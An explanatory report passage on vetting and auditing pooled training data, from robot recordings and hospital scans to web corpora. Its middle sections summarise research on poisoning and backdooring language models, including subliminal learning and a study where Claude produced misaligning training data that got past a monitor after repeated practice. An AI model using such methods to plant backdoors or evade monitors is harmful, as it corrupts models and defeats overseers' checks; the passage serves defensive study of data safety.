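Contributors mainly have to put their data in the required file format. The format helps developers load a dataset but doesn't show whether it is worth loading. Budzianowski and colleagues found vague instructions, a camera blinded by light and failed attempts among the uploads, and note that some datasets are copies of older ones.

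They propose an automatic screen. A model that can interpret images receives the frames of a recording in random order and estimates how close the task is to completion in each. The program scores how closely the model's ordering matches the true one, from near 1 when the task visibly progresses to near 0 when the model cannot follow it. But even with two worked examples, the best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had average scores ranging from 0.41 to 0.97 across four laboratory datasets, so a strict cut-off would have rejected a lot of presumably sound data. Newer models may do better, and a website could run such a screen during upload.

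Web corpora have no admission step for contributors, although website owners can opt out of Common Crawl's crawling. The curators of CommonPool relied on automatic filters and did not vet the sites. Human inspection was not feasible, because one person spending 0.7 seconds on each image would need about 1,200 years of full-time work to look at all 12.8 billion.

### Which faults get through

The ratings below follow from what each procedure examines. They are judgements, not measured detection rates.

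| Procedure | Wrong format | Missing rights | Identifiable people | Carelessness | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Mostly caught in conversion | Contributor's word | Little or no check | Little or no check | Passes |
| The Cancer Imaging Archive | Mostly caught | Officer's signed word | Mostly caught | File errors caught, wrong diagnoses pass | Mostly passes |
| EUCAIM | Mostly caught | Legal and ethics documents | Mostly caught | File errors caught, wrong diagnoses pass | Mostly passes |
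| RoboMIND 2.0 | Mostly caught | Team's own data | Not among the criteria | Visible faults caught | Crude tampering caught |
| LeRobot uploads | Partly caught | Uploader's word | No check | No check | Passes |
| CommonPool | Broken files drop out | No check | Face blurring that users can turn off | Poor captions partly caught | Mostly passes |

The last column is weak because these procedures rely on contributors acting in good faith. A hospital employee who swapped two patients' diagnoses would still submit tidy files without names. A robot operator could perform every task smoothly but slightly wrong and still meet all twelve of RoboMIND's criteria. Protection against deliberate poisoning has to come mostly from other safeguards.

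### Who pays for the checks

American taxpayers fund most of The Cancer Imaging Archive's curation, though contributing hospitals still provide staff time. The archive is short of capacity. According to the National Cancer Institute, the first priority listed at a 2025 workshop on the archive's strategy was to speed up submission by expanding curation and modernising de-identification. In EUCAIM, the hospital does much of the preparation, and if it keeps its data on site, it usually buys and maintains the computers too.

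With open upload, the people who download the data have to check it. If fifty teams use a dataset recorded with a blocked camera, each has to find the fault itself unless an earlier team reports it. Checking the dataset once at the start would take less work. But many small uploads may never have a second user, and inspecting all of them would waste money. It would make more sense to inspect a dataset when people start to use it.

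Curators can also ask contributors to check their own files. The Early Detection Research Network, a US cancer consortium, has software that searches files for patients' details. In a pilot at the University of California, Los Angeles, it raised numerous false alarms, particularly over numbers that resembled social security numbers, according to EDRN (2026). The network plans to let hospitals run an improved version themselves, which would reduce uploads and speed up corrections. The centre would still need to check the files, because the hospitals' own checks would not be independent.

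It is not clear how small that central check can safely be, given that even a rare lapse can expose a patient. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* (Clunie, Prior and colleagues, 2024) reports expert advice that the share of records people inspect should depend on a documented risk assessment. The experts also warned against checking only some types of image for text in the picture.

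### What strict entry leaves out

Strict checks make a pool smaller and remove data unevenly. At La Fe, clinical trials supplied half of the studies the team identified but only 43% of those it prepared. A model trained on the prepared set would learn from relatively fewer trial patients, for reasons unrelated to their cancers.

The Cancer Imaging Archive prefers collections it can make fully public. This probably puts head and neck cancer collections at a disadvantage, because the scans may show a patient's face. Clunie and colleagues report advice to alter the facial features or keep the images private when the risk is too high, but altering the face can spoil the part of the scan that researchers need. In December 2025, the archive announced that the images in one head and neck collection were temporarily unavailable because of new federal policies on controlled-access data. The archive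 no longer hosts controlled-access data directly.

The archive was also asking for scans of healthy people, which help reduce a model's false detections of disease. An advisory group that favours novel collections addressing a clinical need gives researchers little encouragement to offer a thousand normal chest scans, though a cancer archive would be short of these under any rules.

Paperwork may exclude small hospitals too. La Fe is a large university hospital with a research group that wrote its own software for removing patients' identities. A district hospital without such a group might give up, and the pool would then contain mostly patients from university hospitals. EUCAIM reduces this problem by letting institutions join in stages. At the middle stage, researchers can find and query a hospital's collection before it meets the full requirements for training models on the data.

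Quality rules can exclude useful data. RoboMIND's inspectors count a second attempt at a grasp as a fault. If a team discarded every recording with this fault, a robot trained on the rest might have few examples of how to recover from a missed grasp.

Open entry does not produce a balanced pool either. LeRobot has no admissions committee, and more than half of its datasets come from one family of cheap robot arms. Open upload favours people whose hobby produces the data, much as strict checks favour institutions with administrators. Under either policy, a curator who wants a representative pool has to seek out what is missing.

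### Reputation as a substitute for inspection

Open X-Embodiment relied heavily on who its contributors were, which was reasonable up to a point. An established laboratory has a reputation to protect and will probably answer an email about its data. Many of the datasets had also appeared with published research, so somebody had already trained a robot on them.

An institution's reputation is better evidence of good intentions than of careful work. Bennett and colleagues traced the errors in medical submissions to ordinary causes such as incompatible equipment and home-made scripts, which famous hospitals also have. *Data protection, interoperability and governance assessment tool*, a trial survey of health data centres, found that only a third used standards and protocols for data quality, and that the centres did not consistently apply standard practices for deleting direct identifiers.

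An institution's reputation also depends on who is judging it. In a Dutch survey, *The use of outcome data from quality registries to learn and improve*, clinicians generally trusted their own hospital's data more than other hospitals' data. They can't all be right that theirs is better. Trust in all hospitals' data was high in fields such as cardiology, where data managers checked the data and most of it came straight from patients' electronic records. The survey measured confidence, not accuracy, but it suggests that institutions trust one another more easily when somebody checks the data.

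A curator could inspect 20 randomly chosen recordings from each of Open X-Embodiment's 60 datasets, or 1,200 videos in total, in perhaps a week. A visible fault that affects one in ten of a dataset's recordings would appear in the sample 88% of the time, since the chance of missing it is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. A fault in one recording in a thousand would appear only 2% of the time. Sampling would therefore usually catch a laboratory's frequent mistakes, but it would miss most isolated ones and almost any tampering limited to a few recordings.

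## How much harm can one bad contributor do, and does it help to know who supplied what?

Most admission checks would not stop a contributor who set out to do harm. How much this matters depends on how much bad data it takes to change a model. Poisoning means adding data to a training set to give the trained model an unwanted behaviour. Attackers often aim for a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, because the model can then pass ordinary tests.

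### A few hundred documents

Researchers used to measure an attack by the percentage of training data the attacker controlled, and 0.1% was a typical assumption. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. An attacker would also need more documents for a larger corpus, so large models seemed fairly safe.

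In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether attacking a larger model takes more poisoned documents. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

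A contributor's percentage share is therefore a poor measure of the risk. If a curator limits every contributor to 1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens, each could still supply about 1.5 million documents of the same length, some 6,000 times the number that was enough for the attack. Enlarging the pool doesn't help much either. If the pool doubles, each existing contributor's share halves, but the 250 documents are still there. An inspector who reads a random sample would almost certainly miss them.

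The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo with poisoned examples that taught them to answer harmful requests when the cue was present. Developers use refusal examples at this stage, so the result applies fairly directly to alignment data.

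The figure of 250 may not apply to every attack or model. Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Continued training on clean text also slowly weakened a similar backdoor. In some other experiments, the share of poisoned data did matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made models favour a particular country, politician or religion. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000, which is the same 40% share. Rando and Tramèr found in 2023 that poisoning less than about 5% of a set of preference judgements did not produce a backdoor that worked on every kind of request.

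The evidence on model size is mixed too. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones were more susceptible. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that later instruction training removed more of a planted brand preference from larger models than from smaller ones, though its largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters. A small share of poisoned data does not guarantee safety, and the amount needed to do harm seems to depend on the behaviour being planted and the stage of training.

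Web corpora pose a further problem because the owner of a website may not have written everything on it. Graf and colleagues estimate that text from outsiders could reach about 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, even after the usual filtering. Wikipedia, by comparison, makes up 0.067% of the documents in one modern training corpus. Labelling each item with its web address would attribute such outside text to the wrong party.

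### Harmful data that passes inspection

Curators can screen contributions for harmful content, usually by having another AI model judge them. This works when the harm is visible. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that both these AI judges and software that looks for unusual word frequencies stop standard poisoning attacks. But training can change a model in ways nobody would predict from reading the data.

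In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. In the best-known case, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that they misbehaved broadly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) restricts the term to a real change in behaviour outside the subject of the fine-tuning, as opposed to a loss of ability. It also notes that harmless or unrelated training data has produced the effect.

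Another effect is subliminal learning, in which a model trained on a second model's output can pick up a trait of the second model, even when the output has no visible connection to the trait. In one experiment, a model picked up a preference for owls from output that contained only lists of numbers. The original form of the effect requires both models to start from the same base model, but Draganov and colleagues transferred their planted preferences between different model families.

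Contributors can cause such changes without meaning to. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who fine-tuned models on a list of bird names and found that the models adopted a nineteenth-century manner in unrelated conversations. The researchers had at first overlooked that the names were archaic. The list contained no harmful content for a screen to catch.

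A deliberate attacker can do more harm. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a team at Anthropic had the company's model Claude produce training data that would misalign a small research model and get past a monitor resembling Anthropic's own. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded. The team deliberately gave Claude the advantage, and the monitor is only one of several defences the company relies on.

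How far this result applies to a pool depends on how often a contributor can try to get past the screen. A hospital that submits one collection and waits months for a decision learns very little about the screen. A website that automatically shows a score for every upload would give an attacker the same kind of practice that Claude had. Curators could make such practice harder by limiting resubmissions and keeping scores private, but honest contributors would then get less help correcting their data.

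Knowing about an attack in advance may not be enough to stop it either. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that examine or alter the training data, and none consistently removed the planted preference, even though in one test the screening model had a full description of the attack and its target. Examining the trained model sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but this worked less well when the preference was a backdoor.

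### Harmless alone, harmful in a mixture

Training a small model on each contribution and testing how it behaves may reveal problems that reading misses, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this test can fail. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 examples intended to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared, but it never did. They then trained a fresh copy on the same 5,000 examples together with 100,000 clean ones of the same kind. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never when it did not.

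More training does not explain the result, because the model still gave no German answers when the team trained it on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps. Using twenty times as many poisoned examples, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

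A version of the experiment with a harmful behaviour gave similar but weaker results. Before training, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the cue was present. Training on only the bad examples raised this to 6.7%, so a curator who tested the bad contribution separately would have found almost nothing. Training on a mix of 20% bad examples and 80% clean ones raised it to 15.7%. Without the cue, the rate hardly changed.

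Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. If every example in a dataset has the same identifying feature, such as a name, training can't separate the effect of the feature from the effect of the task. Clean examples of the same task without the feature make that separation possible, so the model ties the behaviour to the feature. All the language models in these experiments were small, and the team tested fine-tuning but not training from scratch.

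Pools may create these conditions by accident, because each contributor's data tends to have a recognisable format and the other contributors' data supplies the contrast. Clarke and colleagues propose standardising such features before mixing the data. They have not tested this on real sources, but removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in each of the nine settings they tried.

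Source labels, which identify the contributor of each item, are safer in a separate field that the training program can read but doesn't pass to the model. If a label is in the text that the model trains on, it could become a cue.

Checking each contribution separately is therefore not enough. Someone also has to test a model trained on the combined data, and even that test may miss a backdoor if the testers don't know the cue that triggers it. Source labels allow a more informative test, because a developer can remove one contributor's data, retrain the model and compare the results. O'Neill and colleagues did this to measure the value of the Bridge recordings in the Open X-Embodiment robot pool, and the same procedure could measure harm.

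### Why labels change what is possible

Source labels also change what a training method can achieve in principle. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that if an attacker corrupts each example with probability β, no method can in general guarantee an error below β/(1−β). With β = 0.05, that limit is about 5.3%.

Suppose two possible rules for diagnosing a disease disagree about 5.3% of patients. In a pool of 1,000 records, 950 are honest, and about 50 of those concern the disputed patients and give the correct diagnosis. An attacker fills the other 50 records with disputed patients and the opposite diagnosis. The training program now has about 50 records supporting each rule and no way to choose between them. If it picks the wrong rule, it will misdiagnose 5.3% of new patients. A pool of a million records has the same problem, with about 50,000 records on each side.

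Now suppose the 1,000 records come from 20 hospitals with 50 records each, and one of the hospitals is the attacker. Source labels on the records would break the tie, because the records supporting one rule come from 19 hospitals, with two or three disputed patients each on average, while all the records supporting the other rule come from a single hospital.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that this works in general, under certain assumptions:

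- N sources supply m examples each, and the training method knows which source each example came from.
- More than half of the sources are honest. There are k of them, and the corrupt fraction is α = (N−k)/N.
- All the honest sources draw their examples independently from the same distribution, which means that they see the same mix of cases.
- The type of model is learnable from clean data in a standard sense: with enough examples, the error of every candidate model on the training data comes close to its true error.

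The corrupt sources may replace all their data, see everyone else's, know the training method and work together. Even so, a method exists whose error approaches the best achievable as m grows. In common cases, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error is at most about

1/√(km) + α/√m.

For every pair of sources, the method measures the most that any candidate model's error could differ between them. It keeps only sources that are close to at least half of the others, then trains on all the sources it keeps. Since fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, each one kept must be close to at least one honest source. A corrupt source can pass by supplying data that resembles honest data, but this limits the damage it can do.

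If 20 hospitals supply 10,000 scans each and two are corrupt, the first term of the formula is 0.0024 and the second is 0.0010, for a total of 0.0034. The corresponding figure for a hospital that trained only on its own scans is 0.0100. This illustrates why an honest hospital can gain from pooling even with some bad partners, though the figures are not predicted error rates because the constants are missing.

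If the pool grows to 2,000 hospitals and a tenth of them are still corrupt, the first term shrinks to 0.0002 but the second stays at 0.0010. Reducing the second term requires more scans from each hospital. Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that, whatever method is used, if the corrupt fraction stays constant, some error remains however many sources join, unless the amount of data per source grows. If every source supplies only one example, source labels add no information.

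This is a problem for open collections such as the LeRobot uploads, where datasets for the cheap robot arms average about 15 recordings each. With so few recordings, a curator can hardly tell whether a contributor is dishonest, careless or merely unusual.

This protection requires labels showing which source supplied which data. Konstantinov and colleagues considered a developer who merges all the data and discards the labels, while the corruption remains confined to a fixed set of sources. For some tasks, the error then exceeds α/(8(1−α)), where α is the fraction of corrupt sources, with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however much data there is. With 5% of the sources corrupt, that bound is about 0.7%. Developers usually merge everything when they train on a pool, so a curator who records the labels gains this protection only if developers use them.

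Qiao and Valiant studied a simpler task in 2018, estimating how often each of a fixed set of outcomes occurs. They allowed the honest sources to differ from the true distribution by up to η. In the notation above, their method gets within a constant multiple of η + α/√m of the right answer, and no method can do much better, even with unlimited sources. If 5% of the sources are corrupt, the honest ones all match the true distribution (η = 0) and each source supplies 100 examples, the formula gives 0.005. Without batches, it would be 0.05.

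These theorems are about what is possible with unlimited computing power. The comparison that Konstantinov and colleagues use has to cover every candidate model, which is infeasible for a large neural network.

### Training by agreement

Narang and colleagues have developed a more practical way to use source labels, called Multi-Source Consensus Distillation. It assumes that independently collected datasets for the same task will teach the same useful skill but have different faults. The method has three steps:

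1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each source's data. These copies are the teachers.
2. Discard the original answers in the training data and have the teachers write new ones together, one token at a time, using a rule that favours tokens on which they agree.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new answers.

The simplest rule is the minimum rule. For each possible next token, the program takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Narang and colleagues illustrate the rule with two teachers and three possible tokens.

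| Token | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Lower value | After rescaling | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

Only token a has support from both teachers, so the program always chooses it. Averaging the two teachers would still produce token b a quarter of the time, even though only one teacher supports it.

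The minimum rule works less well when the teachers agree on almost nothing. In another example, the base model gives token b a probability of 0.30, one teacher raises it to 0.92 and the other lowers it to 0.05. The lowest values for the three tokens are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03, so after rescaling b has a probability of 0.38, higher than in the base model. Narang and colleagues therefore offer a base-relative rule, which departs from the base model only where all the teachers move in the same direction, and then only by the smallest of their changes. In this example it keeps b at 0.30.

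The team tested the method on small open models. In some tests, every source taught the model to end its answers with a joke, a stand-in for a useful skill, and each source also had its own fault. In others, the useful skill was working out what a user wants from a spoken-style request, which the base model did 65.8% of the time. Some sources in these tests also contained harmful medical advice.

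| Sources | Student's useful skill | Student's unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each adding its own opening word | 94.1% | 0 of 320 answers |
| Two, each with a hidden animal preference | 86.2% | 0.55 percentage points above the base model |
| Four, one with harmful medical advice | 86.4% | 4 of 80 answers |
| Four, two with harmful medical advice | 87.5% | 3 of 80 answers |
| Four, three with harmful medical advice | 86.7% | 2 of 80 answers |

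The second row is encouraging because the preferences came through subliminal learning, so a content screen would have found nothing. The method worked without anyone specifying which behaviour was unwanted.

The last row looks better than the theorem allows, since three of the four sources were bad. The base-relative rule requires unanimity, so one clean source was enough to block the harmful advice. But one source can block a useful skill in the same way. When Narang and colleagues removed the jokes from one of four sources, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. An attacker who only wanted to spoil the pool could probably exploit this.

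One remedy is a quorum, which requires agreement from only three of the four teachers. This rule produced 104 jokes in 128 answers, but it also let more harm through in the medical test. The teachers' joint answers were harmful in 1 of 80 cases with one bad source, 13 with two and 36 with three. The threshold has to be higher than the number of sources that share a fault and no higher than the number that share the skill, and a curator usually knows neither number.

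The final step does not always preserve the benefit. In a further test with five bad sources and one good one, the teachers using the base-relative rule gave harmful medical advice in 5 of 320 answers, the student in 12, and a model trained on the merged data in 28. The student also showed less of the wanted behaviour, producing 203 jokes compared with the merged model's 280.

All of these tests used sources the team had built. In the four-source medical tests, the good teachers had all trained on the same data and differed only in the random numbers used in training. The same was true of the bad teachers. Real contributors' datasets would overlap much less neatly. The method also requires a separate model for each source, which is feasible for 34 laboratories but not for millions of websites.

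### One actor behind several names

The theorem's guarantee holds even if corrupt sources collude, as long as they are a minority. In a pool of 34 laboratories, it would hold with up to 16 corrupt ones working together. An attacker is unlikely to recruit 17 laboratories, but on a website where anyone can open an account, one person could create 17 contributors in an afternoon. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that a single actor posing as several sources could fake agreement, and they have not tested sources that adapt their data to the agreement rule.

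Identity checks are useful because they help show that two contributors are different organisations, and any method based on counting sources depends on that distinction. A signed agreement from a hospital's legal representative provides this kind of evidence, but almost none about whether the hospital's data is poisoned. A pool that accepts anonymous uploads could treat all unverified accounts as one source, although this would give honest hobbyists very little weight.

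### Separate contributors with the same origin

Separate organisations can still contribute data with the same faults. Suppose ten companies each supply a set of preference judgements, and six of them used the same AI model to write theirs. The source labels show ten contributors, but the judgements have only five independent origins. If the shared model has a hidden bias, that bias will appear in six of the ten sets, and a majority rule will accept it as something to learn.

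Shared sources are probably common in text data, since Longpre and colleagues often found text written by OpenAI models in the datasets they audited. Subliminal learning makes this overlap more worrying, because a bias could pass into several contributors' datasets without any sign that a reader could notice.

A label should identify the data's original source, including any model that wrote it, as well as the uploader. Comparing hashes can reveal when two contributors supplied the same file, but not when the same model wrote two different files. Only the contributors can disclose which model wrote a file, and a dishonest one can lie.

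### Honest sources that differ

Methods that check whether sources agree can easily mistake an honest contributor's unusual data for corrupted data. The theorem assumes that all honest sources draw from the same mix of cases, but one hospital may treat mostly children, another may use an older scanner, and robotics laboratories may record movements under different conventions.

This difficulty is fundamental. An earlier theorem by Qiao, which Konstantinov and colleagues discuss, shows that when honest sources see different kinds of cases, a learner can still find a reliable model for each source, but not a single reliable model for all of them. Loosening the threshold to admit unusual hospitals would also admit an attacker whose data stayed within the same range. The η in Qiao and Valiant's bound is a similar limit, because collecting more data does not reduce it.

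Rejecting unusual sources can be unfair, and it can also make the trained model worse. Removing the Bridge recordings from Open X-Embodiment made the robot much less successful at tasks that appeared only in Bridge. A rule that strictly required sources to agree might have discarded much of the useful data in Bridge, because no other source covered those tasks. When contributors disagree about values, such a rule could also discard a minority's view.

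A curator can reduce the problem by comparing only similar institutions, for example by checking children's hospitals against one another. But smaller groups tolerate fewer bad members. A group of three children's hospitals still has an honest majority if one is corrupt. If there were only two, the curator could see that their data disagreed but couldn't tell which hospital was honest.

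## What can an audit show, and what have audits found?

An audit is a systematic examination of data already in a pool. Curators audit their own pools, developers audit data before training on it, and outsiders sometimes audit data that other people use. Auditors can have people inspect a sample, or write a program that checks every item for faults they thought of in advance. A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, so a sample may have to be very large to include one of them.

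### How much an auditor has to read

Suppose a pool of 260 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough to poison a model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A document picked at random has about one chance in a million of being poisoned. The chance that a random sample of n documents misses all 250 is roughly (1 − 250/260,000,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3.1 million. At a minute per document, one person working full-time would need 25 years to read that many.

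Finding the bad documents looks far easier if all 250 came from one contributor who supplied 10,000 documents. One in 40 of that contributor's documents is then bad, and a random sample of 119, which an auditor could read in two hours, has a 95% chance of including at least one bad document.

But source labels reduce the reading only if the auditor knows which contributor to examine. If the pool has 26,000 contributors with 10,000 documents each, and none looks suspicious, the auditor has to read 119 documents from every contributor. That comes to 3.1 million documents, as many as without the labels.

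Source labels save work when contributors differ in size. Suppose 100 large contributors supplied 2.59 million documents each and 100 small ones supplied 10,000 each. Reading 119 documents from every small contributor takes 11,900 documents and would probably reveal poison in any that had been poisoned. A random sample of 11,900 from the whole pool would include only about 46 documents from all the small contributors combined. The large contributors would still need samples of about 31,000 each. Labelled sampling therefore protects fairly well against a small newcomer, but much less well against someone who gets into a large, established contributor. Labels also let an auditor who finds a bad document read everything else from the same source.

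These figures assume that the auditor recognises a bad document on reading it. Gibberish is easy to spot, but the old-fashioned bird names that gave models a nineteenth-century manner looked harmless to the researchers who chose them. An auditor who can't recognise any of the bad documents won't find them even by reading the entire pool. An auditor who recognises one in ten needs samples ten times larger, which means about 1,200 documents from the single contributor or 31 million from the whole pool.

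A random sample with no faults only puts an upper limit on the fault rate of the whole pool. An auditor who finds no faults in n random items can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 documents that limit is 0.1%, so a pool of 260 million could still contain about 260,000 faulty ones.

Small samples are more useful for finding mistakes that repeat. *RoboAtom* (2026) describes a collection of robot recordings with a label for each short action, such as a grasp. Software copies the labels from reference recordings to other recordings of the same task, so a wrong label in a reference spreads to many of them. The team checked 20 recordings from every combination of dataset and robot, and used what it found to improve the references and the copying method. Even a sample this small would very likely reveal an error that affects most recordings of a task.

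### Two audits of robot data

Programs can check every trajectory in a pool for faults that show up in the numbers, the video or the text of the instructions. *ABot-MO* (2026) describes a robot model whose developers combined six public collections, with more than seven million trajectories in total, and discarded about 16% of the trajectories.

Some instructions were blank or contained only meaningless characters. Some videos were black, badly blurred or filmed by a wrist camera that could not see the workspace. Other trajectories were suspiciously long or short, or contained sudden jumps. The team also threw out trajectories when it could not tell what the action numbers meant, for example which notation a laboratory had used for rotation. The movements in those trajectories may have been good, and a line of documentation would have let the team keep them.

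Two-thirds of the resulting pool came from OXE-AugE, a set of copies of Open X-Embodiment recordings altered to show more types of robot. If the audit missed a fault in an original recording, its altered copies may well repeat it.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, report a much lower figure. They converted parts of six collections to one format, giving 972,324 trajectories and 10,207.57 hours, and ran four numerical checks on every frame:

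- whether the speed or acceleration jumps abruptly;
- whether the joint angles put the gripper where the recording has it, to within 1 cm and 2 degrees;
- whether any value is far outside the usual range;
- whether the arm moves in the direction of the command.

The checks flagged 135.12 hours, or 1.32% of the total.

| Collection | Hours checked | Hours flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
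| InternData-A1 (real and simulated) | 3,701.5 | 102.4 | 2.77% |
| Galaxea | 462.3 | 11.0 | 2.38% |
| AgiBot World Beta | 2,539.8 | 14.3 | 0.56% |
| AgiBot World 2026 (real and simulated) | 621.9 | 2.1 | 0.33% |
| ABC-130k | 2,716.3 | 5.3 | 0.19% |
| RoboMIND | 165.7 | 0.1 | 0.07% |

The second pool's fault rate is a twelfth of the first's, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the first team counted whole trajectories and the second counted frames. If 16% of the trajectories in a pool each had a fault lasting 8% of their length, the first method would give 16% and the second 1.3%. The teams also looked for different faults. Ye's four checks cover only numerical data, so a trajectory with black video and a meaningless instruction would pass. Most of the data was different too, since Open X-Embodiment and its altered copies supplied about 83% of the first pool and none of the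 second.

The design of the numerical checks also keeps the second figure low. Ye's team set the limits for each part of the data from that part's own values. If nearly all speeds in a set of recordings lie between 0 and 0.5 metres per second, the check flags only speeds above 5.5. This catches glitches but passes recordings that are consistently wrong. When a recording lacks the information needed for a check, the program marks the check as unavailable and does not flag the recording. *SCAP* (2026) was stricter, and excluded 2,421 hours for lacking data on the gripper's position and another 2,001 hours that it could not validate.

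Ye and colleagues warn that their rate applies to one set of rules and does not show that a robot trained on the remaining data would perform better. The joint-angle check flagged 92.5 hours, more than any other check, but some of those flags may come from an inaccurate model of the arm rather than bad recordings.

The choice of check can greatly affect how many faults an audit finds in RoboMIND. Ye's team flagged 0.07% of it. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a check on whether recorded commands and positions agree, and 81% of the trajectories from one type of arm in RoboMIND failed it. These results could both be correct, because Ye's team used only selected parts of the collection and skipped comparisons when data was missing. But a developer who saw only one of the figures might think RoboMIND almost faultless or avoid it altogether, depending on which figure it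 was.

Papers have also differed in how much of the Open X-Embodiment data they kept. *SCAP* kept nothing from a copy in the LeRobot format. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) kept 1.2 million trajectories from the dataset but blanked out individual values that looked wrong.

Some exclusions depend on what the developer wants the robot to learn. *Cloak* (2026) reports dropping every trajectory marked as a failure from DROID, a large collection recorded with one type of robot arm. This removed about 22% of 95,000 trajectories. The filter in *Green-VLA* (2026) checks that the gripper opens, closes and opens again, as it should when a robot picks something up and puts it down. A robot that drops a cup and picks it up again would break that pattern. But Ye and colleagues list failures and recoveries among the data that robotics most lacks. One team may be right to discard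 a trajectory that another team needs, so a single quality score for a pool would mislead some of its users.

### One command, two movements

The hardest faults to find in pooled robot data are those where every dataset follows its own rules correctly. For example, in the command (0.10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), the first three numbers give a position in metres, the next three a rotation and the last the opening of the gripper. If the gripper is 50 cm in front of the robot's base, in a laboratory that records relative positions the command moves it 10 cm forward, to 60 cm. In a laboratory that records absolute positions, the same command pulls it back 40 cm, to 10 cm from the base.

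The same problem arises in reverse during training. To record a forward movement of 10 cm, the first laboratory writes 0.10 and the second writes 0.60. If a model trained on the raw numbers output their average, 0.35, it would move the first robot 35 cm forward and the second 15 cm back. O'Neill and colleagues scaled each dataset's numbers separately before training on Open X-Embodiment. Scaling can bring the numbers into a similar range, but it doesn't convert positions into movements.

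A program that looks for jumps and extreme values would find nothing wrong in either laboratory's data. The conflict appears only when someone compares the datasets or checks them against the geometry of the arm. The Qwen team did this and found that datasets used different joint-angle conventions for the same robot model. It also found positions off by a constant amount because laboratories had measured from different points on the tool. The team corrected these offsets and kept the data.

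Marrie, Pacaud and colleagues (2026) chose another solution in *REKI*. They corrected signs that differed between datasets and converted all rotations to one notation, but kept each dataset's own type of control and told the model in its instructions which type each example used. This loses less data, although somebody still has to find out each dataset's conventions.

### The same cleaning, over and over

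Many teams have done this work separately on the same data. In 2026, six papers each cleaned recordings from RoboMIND: *ABot-MO*, *SCAP*, the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, Ye et al., Marrie et al. and Fan et al. *CogACT2* (2026) assembled 2.5 million robot trajectories, correcting wrongly named cameras, recalculating missing positions from joint angles and standardising the coordinates.

Their rules differ, partly because people set them by hand. *Physical Words* (2026) started with the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, then adjusted every threshold manually. Two careful teams could therefore reject quite different parts of the same collection. The disagreement has some value, since a second audit exposed the problem in RoboMIND. But most of the repetition is wasted effort, because each team has to rediscover the same misnamed cameras and reversed signs.

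A correction helps other people only if they can apply it to their own copy. Ye and colleagues deleted nothing and published a mark for each frame, so developers can see which frames failed and choose to keep them. It is better still to fix the fault at its source. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) describes a group of robots whose operators found that errors in joint sensors were making trained robots drift slowly. They added a correction for each robot, and every dataset they converted afterwards was free of the fault. Only the people who run the robots can do this, but the data in older pools often comes from projects that have ended.

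### Faults in hospital scans

Hospital archives can be at least as untidy, even where the scans served doctors well. *Curation of myeloma observational study MALIMAR using XNAT* (Doran, Barfoot and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of whole-body MRI scans of people with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and some healthy volunteers. The collection began with 796 scanning sessions from two British hospitals, made on three scanners over ten years.

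The scanners produced separate images of fat and water. In about 10% of the sessions used, the two were swapped, sometimes throughout the body and sometimes in only one region. A radiologist can usually see the swap and allow for it, but a model trained on the swapped images would learn the wrong appearance for healthy marrow. The team found no convenient automatic test at the time, so one member checked all the data.

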